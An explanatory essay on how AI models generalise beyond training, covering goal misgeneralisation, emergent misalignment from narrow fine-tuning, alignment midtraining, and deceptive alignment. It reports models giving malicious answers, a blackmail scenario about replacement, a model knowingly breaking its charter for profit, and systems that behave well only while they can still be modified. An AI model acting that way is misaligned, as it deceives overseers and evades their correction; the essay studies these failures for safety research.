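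An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal only partly matches the right one in training. In another of the games, the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

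The failure in CoinRun became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. More varied training worked here partly because the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

### Narrow training with broad effects

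Further training can change a language model's behavior on topics that the training didn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a case of this, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone couldn't explain it.

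Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in models without earlier safety training, so it can't depend on undoing that training.

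In other experiments, Wang and colleagues made a reasoning model broadly misaligned just by rewarding it for incorrect answers, without giving it any examples to imitate. The reward was a single number per answer, which contains very little information about how to behave elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation of misbehaviour that the model already had.

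Questions about dictators are far from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data contains plenty of text about them. The fine-tuning examples fit both "write insecure code" and "act like someone who would harm the user", and the second rule also applies outside programming. But a model that gives malicious answers in a chat isn't necessarily pursuing anything over time, so such answers are weaker evidence of a directed failure than the CoinRun result is.

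The effect also has limits. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes it as broad but uneven across questions. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Nadaf did not replicate the security-course control result in a smaller model. Training on the educational version produced 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure version. Models may therefore differ in whether the stated purpose of an example affects what they learn.

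In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. A small dataset can therefore repair a model's conduct on many topics, but it can also make that conduct worse.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

If behaviour can spread this widely, developers might be able to spread good behaviour deliberately. One proposal is *alignment midtraining*, which continues pretraining on many documents about AI systems that behave well, before post-training begins. This is meant to lead the model to interpret its post-training examples as the behaviour of such a system.

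Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reported encouraging early results in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems face a temptation and act well. They then gave the models short scenarios with a choice between a good and a bad action. Models trained with these documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 6% and 40%. The models trained with the documents kept an advantage after post-training. However, the unmatched questions still offered two options in scenarios about similar risks, so they were not very far from the documents.

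In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested whether the effect reaches further, using three versions of a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding and question answering, but no safety training, which might have obscured the effect of the documents. The three models did about equally well on two tests of general ability.

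The version trained on good examples did best on Tice and colleagues' own questions, and the version trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The next seven tests were chat evaluations, which were less like the documents. One used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception, and another gave the model a reason to blackmail someone who planned to replace it. The two versions trained on extra documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The version trained on good examples did better on the blackmail test, while the one trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may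 have made the topic more salient to the models, however the AI in them behaved.

In the last tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests gave a model the chance to secretly break rules, and others gave it coding problems it could pass only by cheating. Different versions did better on different tests, but the average scores of the three did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence that success on questions close to the training documents does not predict behavior in agent tasks. The reason the effect faded is less clear. It may be that agent tasks are too far from the documents, but the researchers also found that the harm from bad examples tended to disappear during the later reasoning training. The study used a single dataset, and safety training might strengthen or weaken the effect in a finished assistant.

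Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied a simpler choice more closely. Their models had to assign a ship to a trade route, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. One model trained first on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the same ship satisfied the charter and maximised profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as the first model did.

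The 2% of CoinRun levels with a moved coin had a similarly large effect. Only examples that distinguish the two goals can favour one over the other, so a few can have a lot of influence. The researchers added these examples to CoinRun on purpose, but a large post-training dataset may contain some that nobody knows about.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the documents described but the later examples never demonstrated. The model almost always followed the five demonstrated rules. It followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. Reading about the charter raised a smaller model's rate only from 26% to 37%. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of examples, a model that reasoned before answering often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose profit anyway. Knowing a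 rule and endorsing it in conversation are therefore poor evidence that a model will follow it. However, the task is fictional, and the researchers caution that leading developers may use different methods.

### The leap from safe training to dangerous use

In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories acted on real outside systems during tests. These cases are only partly evidence about distribution shift. If a set-up mistake connects a test to the internet, real systems may look like the simulated ones in training, and the agent may be doing something familiar that now has real consequences. Training may also have rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, in which case they were already misbehaving in training. The clearest evidence would be an agent that respects restrictions throughout training and stops doing so because the situation is new.

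Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that advanced AI makes a much larger shift unavoidable. He argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that developers can't let a system try to kill people and then penalise it for succeeding. They have to train it where failure is harmless and rely on it to keep behaving well where failure would do harm. Greater ability also changes the conditions by giving a system new options, so some problems may not appear at safe levels of ability. For example, a system may start to fake good behaviour only once it is capable enough to do so, and it may have no real chance to replace its operators until it is already dangerous.

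Yudkowsky also thinks developers can't avoid the leap by keeping the system's abilities close to its training. A system that could prevent others from building dangerous AI would have to do things nobody could rehearse thousands of times. It would also be able to do tasks its developers didn't want it to do, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

Some dangerous situations almost certainly can't be part of training, so safety in them depends on generalisation. It doesn't follow that the generalisation will fail. Yudkowsky considers failure nearly certain with current methods, but that conclusion also requires that these situations differ greatly from training and that the first serious mistake is fatal. If ability grows gradually, developers can study systems just below the dangerous level. He accepts that deliberately producing later problems early could help,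 but only if developers foresee the right problems and the solutions still work when the stakes are real.

The midtraining studies support a modest version of his concern, since the benefits of midtraining faded or disappeared in conditions much closer to training than the ones he worries about. They don't show what a far more capable system would do with a real chance to seize power, because none of the models they tested had that chance.

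### Whether a directed failure leaves traces in training

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees some hope of catching a model that would skilfully pursue the wrong goal before it fails. The forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes and debates his argument, which starts from the premise that such pursuit requires intelligence. *Gradient descent*, the usual training procedure, makes small changes to a model's parameters that reduce its loss, so it can only develop intelligent machinery that does something on the training data. The machinery behind such a failure must therefore have run during training without causing obvious trouble, and researchers who can inspect a model's internal workings might find it there.

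The person who started the thread restated this as a stronger conjecture, that an agent too far from its training to be aligned won't act intelligently either. One reply points out that CoinRun is a counterexample, because the agent played competently while ignoring its intended goal. But CoinRun fits Christiano's own argument well. The agent had run right, jumped and avoided enemies in training, and measurements of the critic showed that the coin hardly affected its estimates. Those measurements would still have led to a wrong prediction about the permeable wall. The critic's estimates were highest in front of the wall, but the agent ran through it. Finding the mechanisms that a failure will reuse is easier than predicting what they will do in new conditions.

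Research on emergent misalignment provides some of the best evidence for this reuse in language models. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and compared the features before and after harmful fine-tuning. One feature was strongly associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In some cases, researchers could detect signs of misalignment from this feature before they appeared in tests of the models' answers.

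Nadaf looked for the internal activity behind misaligned answers before any harmful fine-tuning. He had a model read the same text twice, with instructions that described the speaker once as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. Blocking this pattern during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified similar features in four models and linked them to pretraining documents about villains and domination.

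These results support Christiano's claim about reuse more than his hope about detection. A language model probably needs some representation of cruelty and deception to predict novels and news reports, so finding one doesn't show that the model will misbehave. Researchers also need to know which new situations will activate it. A monitor could watch for its activation while the model is in use, but the researchers in these studies already knew what kind of failure they were looking for. Nadaf's way of blocking the pattern also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. One commenter in the thread agrees that the machinery must run in training but sees little hope of finding an arbitrary hidden trigger before anyone has seen an example of it.

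### Whether competence generalises better than good conduct

Another reply in the thread suggests that the abstractions a model's alignment depends on may fail sooner than those its abilities depend on. Some researchers expect this to be the usual pattern, because training selects for competence more reliably than for good values. Nearly every task rewards a model for understanding the world and reasoning well, so even badly designed training makes it more capable. Good values improve its score only as far as graders recognise and reward them. If graders prefer flattery to honesty, training reinforces flattery, and a preference for simple rules won't correct this.

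A model can also detect mistakes in competence more easily than flaws in its goals. A coding agent can find its errors by running the program, but a model that has learned to flatter people gets no error message when it does so. If it examines its own behaviour, it will apply the values it already has, and may therefore judge the flattery successful.

This argument identifies a real asymmetry, and it is strongest where graders make systematic mistakes. The reasoning model that quoted the charter and then chose profit is a small example, since it kept the knowledge but not the matching conduct. But good conduct can also generalise. The harmless examples that reversed emergent misalignment improved answers on many topics they didn't cover. In OpenAI's midtraining study, all the chat scores except those for blackmail improved during reinforcement learning that included no safety training. If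 training for competence steadily displaced good conduct, we would expect those scores to get worse. However, the improvement may be partly superficial, because the models could have become better at recognising a test.

A model that aims to do what people intend can also correct its other values by asking people or studying what they write. This would give its values something like the outside check that an interpreter gives a program. It works only if training teaches the model that aim well enough to persist in new conditions, so the disagreement is partly about how precise the aim has to be.

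### Reliability without human-like motives

Carlsmith thinks an AI system with strange motives could still behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, which is all he requires. He is replying to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who argue that current methods will give AI systems strange, inhuman motives, and that these will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith accepts that the motives may well be strange, but he compares such systems to image classifiers, which also work in non-human ways. Tiny changes to a picture that wouldn't fool a person can fool a classifier, yet classifiers can still be reliable enough on new pictures.

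He imagines two AI systems, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The two concepts must differ somewhere, but the second system is still safe if they agree in every dangerous situation it encounters. People's ideas of honesty also differ in odd cases, and we still trust many of them in situations we haven't seen them face.

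Carlsmith also distinguishes recognising a concept from maximising it. A classifier that has learned a slightly wrong concept of a cat will usually label new photographs correctly, but a system that searches for the most cat-like image possible may produce something that isn't a cat. He would prefer AI systems that use honesty to filter out unacceptable actions over systems that shape the whole future to match their values, because small errors should matter less in a filter.

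A filter's rare errors can still matter a great deal if the system searches hard for ways past it. Suppose a filter wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. A system that seldom considers harmful plans will rarely find one that passes. If its search covers 10,000 such plans and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor" and thinks limiting a system's options can make it less severe. His argument is therefore most convincing for moderately capable systems with few dangerous options.

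The comparison with image classifiers also depends on how reliable a system has to be. The drop in accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new photographs may be tolerable in a system that sorts pictures, but a similar failure rate would be far too high in one that must refuse to cause a disaster. Carlsmith agrees that the standard must be radically higher for systems that could destroy the world. He also sets aside systems that deliberately mislead their developers, and concedes that strange motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives to turn down power. For less capable systems, he proposes experiments that train a model to choose acceptable options in some situations and then measure what it chooses in others.

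## Predicting unfamiliar behaviour from familiar behaviour

The experiments Carlsmith proposes would measure a model's choices in situations that researchers can stage. For other situations, researchers have to predict what the model will do from what they already know about it. The method that takes the fewest resources relies on patterns across many models whose performance researchers have measured in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and it doesn't require looking inside the model.

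### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied more than 3,000 image-recognition models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They trained a set of models on one dataset, then measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from the same source and on images from a different source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

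The line appears on the *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. With slope $a$ and intercept $b$, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})+b$$

Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.8. A model with 95% accuracy on familiar images, or 1.64 on the probit scale, then gets 1.64 − 0.8 = 0.84 on unfamiliar images, which converts back to about 80%. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar images gets about 68% on unfamiliar ones, so a five-point difference on familiar images corresponds to a difference of about twelve points on unfamiliar ones.

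For ImageNet and the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, a line relating accuracy on the two sets explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. For satellite images from later years, a line explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. Training for longer, or on more of the same data, moved models along the line but not off it. Such a line is much more informative than the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues because it can precisely predict a large drop in accuracy, while the bound is useful only when the two error rates are close.

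Miller and colleagues prove that a line must appear in one simple case. There are two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and the inputs in each are scattered around the point $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. In the new setting, $\mu$ is multiplied by $\alpha$ and moved a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and the scatter is multiplied by $\gamma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ (scaled to length 1) answers with the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Its familiar accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, and substituting the new mean and scatter gives

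$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is close to zero. All the classifiers then lie near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

This argument requires the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses $\Delta$, the line can disappear. It can also disappear if the scatter changes shape as well as size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to small photographs. A line explained only 44% of the variation among models when the noise was independent in every pixel, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

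### Where the line fails

Researchers need labelled examples from the new setting to find the slope and intercept, so they can't draw the line for a setting that nobody has sampled. In some cases, accuracy in the two settings also doesn't follow a line. For example, models trained on the Camelyon17 dataset have to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

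Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on unfamiliar data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern vanished when the researchers pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse relations, of varying strength, in four of five other datasets. In such cases, a developer who picks the model with the best familiar accuracy will reject the ones that would have done best in the new setting.

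This can happen when a model relies on something that predicts the answer in one setting but misleads in another, as the identity of the hospital did in the pneumonia study. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data and irrelevant features can together reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data.

A strong linear relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can also hide failures on part of the unfamiliar data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched several benchmarks for groups of unfamiliar examples where the relation does not hold, and found them even when it held for the benchmark as a whole. Such a search tends to find some exceptions by chance, but these groups were coherent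 in meaning, so chance is a less likely explanation. A hospital could therefore correctly predict a model's average accuracy on its patients and still be wrong about its accuracy for one group of them.

A language model's performance on one unfamiliar dataset may be a poor predictor of its performance on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested two families of language models, OLMo2 and OPT, on several unfamiliar datasets at successive points during fine-tuning. They examined whether better performance on one of these datasets went with better performance on another, after controlling for performance on familiar data. They found no general trend, and whether performance on two datasets was positively or negatively related depended strongly on the model.

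### Agreement instead of labels

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to predict accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled examples. Their method uses the *agreement* between two classifiers, which is the share of inputs to which they give the same answer. When models' accuracies in the familiar and new settings lie on a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks usually does too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

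To make a prediction, researchers measure how often each pair in a set of networks agrees on familiar inputs and on new ones, then fit a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale. If the line fits well, they use its slope and intercept to convert a network's accuracy on familiar inputs into a prediction for the new ones. For ImageNet and its new photographs, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, while the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a network with 76% accuracy on familiar inputs, the accuracy line gives about 64% and the agreement line about 66%, so predicting without labels for the new inputs would overestimate accuracy by about two percentage points. Where the agreement line fitted well, Baek and colleagues' predictions had an average error of at most 2%.

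On Camelyon17, agreement fitted a line even less well than accuracy did, so a poor fit for agreement can be a sign that the method's predictions are unreliable. But it isn't clear why the two lines should match, and Baek and colleagues found matching slopes only for neural networks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the result to language models fine-tuned for question answering, including models built on different pretrained models. Its predictions for images were less consistent. The average error, relative to the true accuracy, was about 2% on a close copy of a familiar test set and about 15% on corrupted ImageNet pictures, even after the researchers excluded corruptions for which agreement fitted a line poorly.

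*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting a model's accuracy in a new setting without labels from that setting, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Each method was scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses that order. The table gives the results for agreement and for a method based on confidence. The confidence method chooses a threshold using familiar data, then takes the share of new inputs with confidence above that threshold as the predicted accuracy. The last column shows how many of the ten methods scored above 0.7.

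| Dataset | What changes | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruption | 0.991 | 0.951 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, same procedure | 0.996 | 0.993 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | art, cartoons and toys | 0.926 | 0.742 | 4 |
| TerraInc | wildlife cameras in new places | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | another hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 | 2 |
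| CheXpert | X-rays of women who are ill | −0.530 | 0.052 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which Yu and colleagues note are also the shifts that earlier studies used most. They did worst when the new data came from a group for which an accidental correlation gives the wrong answer. In one dataset of faces, most of the blond people in the training data were women, so the models tended to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. Agreement between models can also be misleading when they have all learned the same accidental correlation, because they can all be wrong together, much as the ReLU networks of Rocha and colleagues made large errors in common.

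Even when they work, these methods predict only average accuracy, and they need a sample of the new inputs.

### A model's forecasts of its own behaviour

A language model can answer questions about hypothetical situations, including what it would do in them. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on examples of the first one's behaviour and gave it the same prediction task. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, even when the second was generally more capable. The first model still predicted itself well after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour with more training. These results suggest that it used information about itself that its past answers don't contain.

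Binder and colleagues found this advantage only on simple tasks. They could not produce it on more complex tasks or on tasks that required generalisation outside the training distribution, where forecasts would be most useful. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models without such special training about grammar and likely next words. A model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

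Language models consistently overestimate their chances of success on harder work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed.

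A forecast is itself an output of the model, so it may be unreliable when the question is about a very unfamiliar situation. Baines and colleagues' model endorsed its charter but usually chose profit, which is a reason to trust forecasts about conduct even less. Forecasts are more useful when researchers can check a sample of them against behaviour in similar situations, but they can't do this for the most dangerous situations.

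### Knowledge of the mechanism

If researchers knew what a model computes, they could work out its response to a new input without relying on that input's resemblance to old ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested a modest version of this idea in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial classification task. The models followed several different rules on unfamiliar inputs. Some of these rules were hierarchical, meaning that they treated the input as units nested inside larger units. Models whose attention followed a hierarchical pattern on familiar inputs usually followed a hierarchical rule on unfamiliar ones.

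Surprisingly, this prediction worked even for models that could still follow the rule after researchers removed the attention pattern. The pattern was therefore a symptom of how the model would generalise, and not always part of the cause. This makes the method more like accuracy on the line than an engineer's calculation. Researchers learned what the pattern predicted by comparing many models whose unfamiliar behaviour they could measure, but nobody has hundreds of comparable frontier models whose behaviour in a real crisis is known.

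The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit separate from ARC Prize, hopes to calculate a model's behaviour from the structure in its parameters. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the plan. Researchers would record structure as it forms during training and give this record to an estimator, along with a description of the inputs the model will receive. The estimator would calculate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

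This approach is attractive because nobody has to see a failure first. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 5) and x has a standard normal distribution. The unit is active on about one input in 3.5 million, so a thousand random inputs would almost certainly give an average output of zero. The true average is tiny but positive, and the formula for the normal distribution gives it without any sampling. For networks with many layers, ARC starts with a statistical summary of the inputs (their mean, variance and more detailed measures of shape) and calculates the same kind of summary for each layer in turn. For simple layered networks with *random* weights and normally distributed inputs, this can estimate the average output more efficiently than sampling.

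The rule behind such estimators is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose we want to know whether numbers below $2^{30}$ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We score each number +1 if even and −1 if odd, then estimate the average score. If we check 100 numbers and find 60 even and 40 odd, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. The alternative is to assume that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another, so checking 100 numbers changes our estimates only for those 100. The estimated average is then 20 divided by $2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. These assumptions could be wrong, but ARC responds that there would then be some structural reason, which researchers could find and add to the estimator.

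The ideas for doing this are still half-formed. Trained networks are full of structure, but according to the essay, its author and his colleagues don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use it. The essay calls continued failure to find such an example "a huge red flag". Looking only at the finished parameters may not be enough, because cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. The plan therefore depends on watching the training process.

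Describing the inputs is another obstacle. For ordinary use, ARC would infer the description from samples, reasoning that the world, unlike the model, hasn't been optimised to look good to the people checking it. In principle, a structural estimator could also work from a description of inputs that nobody has sampled, which none of the statistical methods can do. But somebody would have to write that description, and Madan's adviser doubted that anyone could do this even for pictures of dogs. If the description leaves out the situation that matters, the estimate won't cover it, even if it is accurate for the inputs described.

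### A car on a dry track

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, argues that there is no substitute for this kind of knowledge. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) describes how his former colleagues built devices that had to work the first time in places where nobody could test them. One was a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere, and it worked in space. The engineers had a model that predicted the performance of the whole component from the properties of each part. They tested the component for heat, vibration and radiation, and compared many measurements with the model's predictions, because a mismatch could reveal something they had overlooked even if the component passed.

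Byrnes argued that this understanding let scientists apply laboratory results to the Sun, and that nobody has anything comparable for advanced AI. One reader replied that engineers could still make AI extremely reliable at much narrower tasks, and that larger systems would benefit from reliable parts. Byrnes compared this to a plan for building safe cars that covers only slow driving on a warm, dry indoor track. A car could be 99.99% reliable there and 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, at high speed in cold rain. He said his objection didn't depend on the complicated effects of having billions of cars on the road, because a single car would fail in the rain. The reader still thought testing small systems was worthwhile, and thought they still disagreed only about how much it would help with the larger problem.

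Another reader suggested that a datacentre full of AI systems could gain reliability from redundancy, as institutions do with unreliable people. If three systems each fail independently in one case in a thousand, all three fail together in one case in a billion. But copies of one model have the same parameters, so an unfamiliar input that makes one fail may well make the others fail too. Relying on redundancy therefore requires evidence that the systems fail on different inputs, which is hard to get for untested conditions.

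The claim that only deep understanding is enough is too strong if taken literally. Miller and colleagues predicted accuracy on new photographs very well without knowing how their models recognised anything, and the crude colour correction that Aguilar and colleagues tried on tissue images worked as well as the one based on physics. But in both cases the researchers had data from the new setting showing that the method worked. Camelyon17 shows what can go wrong without such data. Byrnes's argument is much stronger for the conditions he is concerned with, such as AI systems that invent new technologies and could permanently take power, because developers can't sample these conditions at all before they matter.

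Byrnes argues that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. If the worry is that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the yield and then one with a fifth gives little reassurance about the full-size version. The analogy depends on the smaller tests giving no sign of what is coming. They would be very informative if researchers knew how the danger grows with yield, but that is the kind of understanding Byrnes is asking for.

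In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), the charity executive and AI commentator Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. A test crash gives a good though imperfect indication of what would happen in a real one, and a fault that gets through usually leads to some accidents and a recall. AI testing may lack both advantages, because a capable system may be able to recognise a test and because one failure could be irreversible. Karnofsky compares the situation to King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. A system that wants to avoid modification has a reason to behave well while people can still modify it, and that reason disappears once they can't. Its behaviour could therefore change because people had lost that ability, and a longer record of good behaviour in tests would do little to rule this out.

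Karnofsky thinks that inspecting a model's internal workings might help, since it should be harder for a system to disguise these than to behave well for a while. But even a perfect prediction would not meet Byrnes's requirement that people have some way to judge whether the predicted behaviour is acceptable. The engineers of the solar probe could judge this because they knew exactly what their component should do. People would still need a way to judge the behaviour of an AI system that founds companies and works with ideas nobody has had yet.

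## Using reflection to judge behaviour in unfamiliar cases

Predicting what a model will do doesn't settle whether it should do it. This hardly matters for the pneumonia classifier, because a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, and later tests usually show which. But some new situations have no agreed right answer, because people formed their standards before the question came up. Suppose a company requires its founder to read every contract before it takes effect, and an AI system then starts negotiating ten thousand contracts an hour. To judge whether the system complies with the rule, people first have to decide what the rule was for.

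### Adjusting principles and judgements together

Philosophers have a standard account of how people make such decisions, and Nelson Goodman gave an early version of it for inference. We judge a rule of inference by whether it leads to conclusions we accept, and a particular inference by whether it follows rules we accept. When the two conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought no other justification was available or necessary.

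John Rawls applied the same idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state in which someone's principles and judgements about cases agree, after they have revised both. Rawls began with the judgements people are surest of, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and looked for principles that fit them. He then used those principles for guidance on how a society should distribute wealth and authority, where people are much less sure. This step from firm judgements through principles to uncertain cases is the part that matters for unfamiliar situations. Rawls treated even the firm judgements as provisional, since a convincing principle can overturn one of them.

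### The reflection test

A forum comment on *Sticky goals*, a 2022 proposal for an experiment on deceptive alignment, applies a similar idea to AI models. A model is *deceptively aligned* if it has an unintended goal but behaves well in training because it understands that training would otherwise change it. The commenter calls this "a failure of reflection", meaning that the model isn't in equilibrium with its *episodes*, the sample situations it acts in. If a bad behaviour appears in the episodes, either the checkers failed to notice and correct it, or somebody extended the model to new situations in the wrong way. The commenter treats a behaviour that never appears in the episodes as absent from the model.

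That last claim applies only within the model's *scope*, the range of situations in which people have examined, corrected and accepted its behaviour. The commenter thinks that nobody should knowingly use a model outside this range, and that developers should widen it with training data produced for the purpose by systems that are already aligned.

Combining this rule with the philosophers' method gives a procedure for moving into unfamiliar territory, the *reflection test*:

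1. Settle judgements about familiar episodes, along with principles that fit them.
2. Generate episodes that are slightly less familiar.
3. Work out what the same standards require there, before looking at the model's answers.
4. Compare the model's behaviour with the result.
5. Correct the model, then try it on fresh episodes of the same kind.
6. If it does well, widen the scope to include such episodes, and start again from there.

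The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because a fluent answer can easily influence the person who is supposed to be judging it.

### Two rounds with an insulin assistant

Suppose a hospital assistant advises nurses about insulin, which lowers blood sugar, and all its training data come from patients who inject insulin every day. A panel of doctors, nurses and patients reviews a few hundred familiar episodes. One of the panel's principles is that the assistant should follow the prescribed schedule. But the panel also judges that a patient who is vomiting and can't eat may need less than the usual dose, because very low blood sugar can kill. The panel is surer of this judgement than of the principle, so it amends the principle. The assistant should now follow the schedule unless this would make the patient's blood sugar dangerous, and should tell a doctor whenever it suggests a change.

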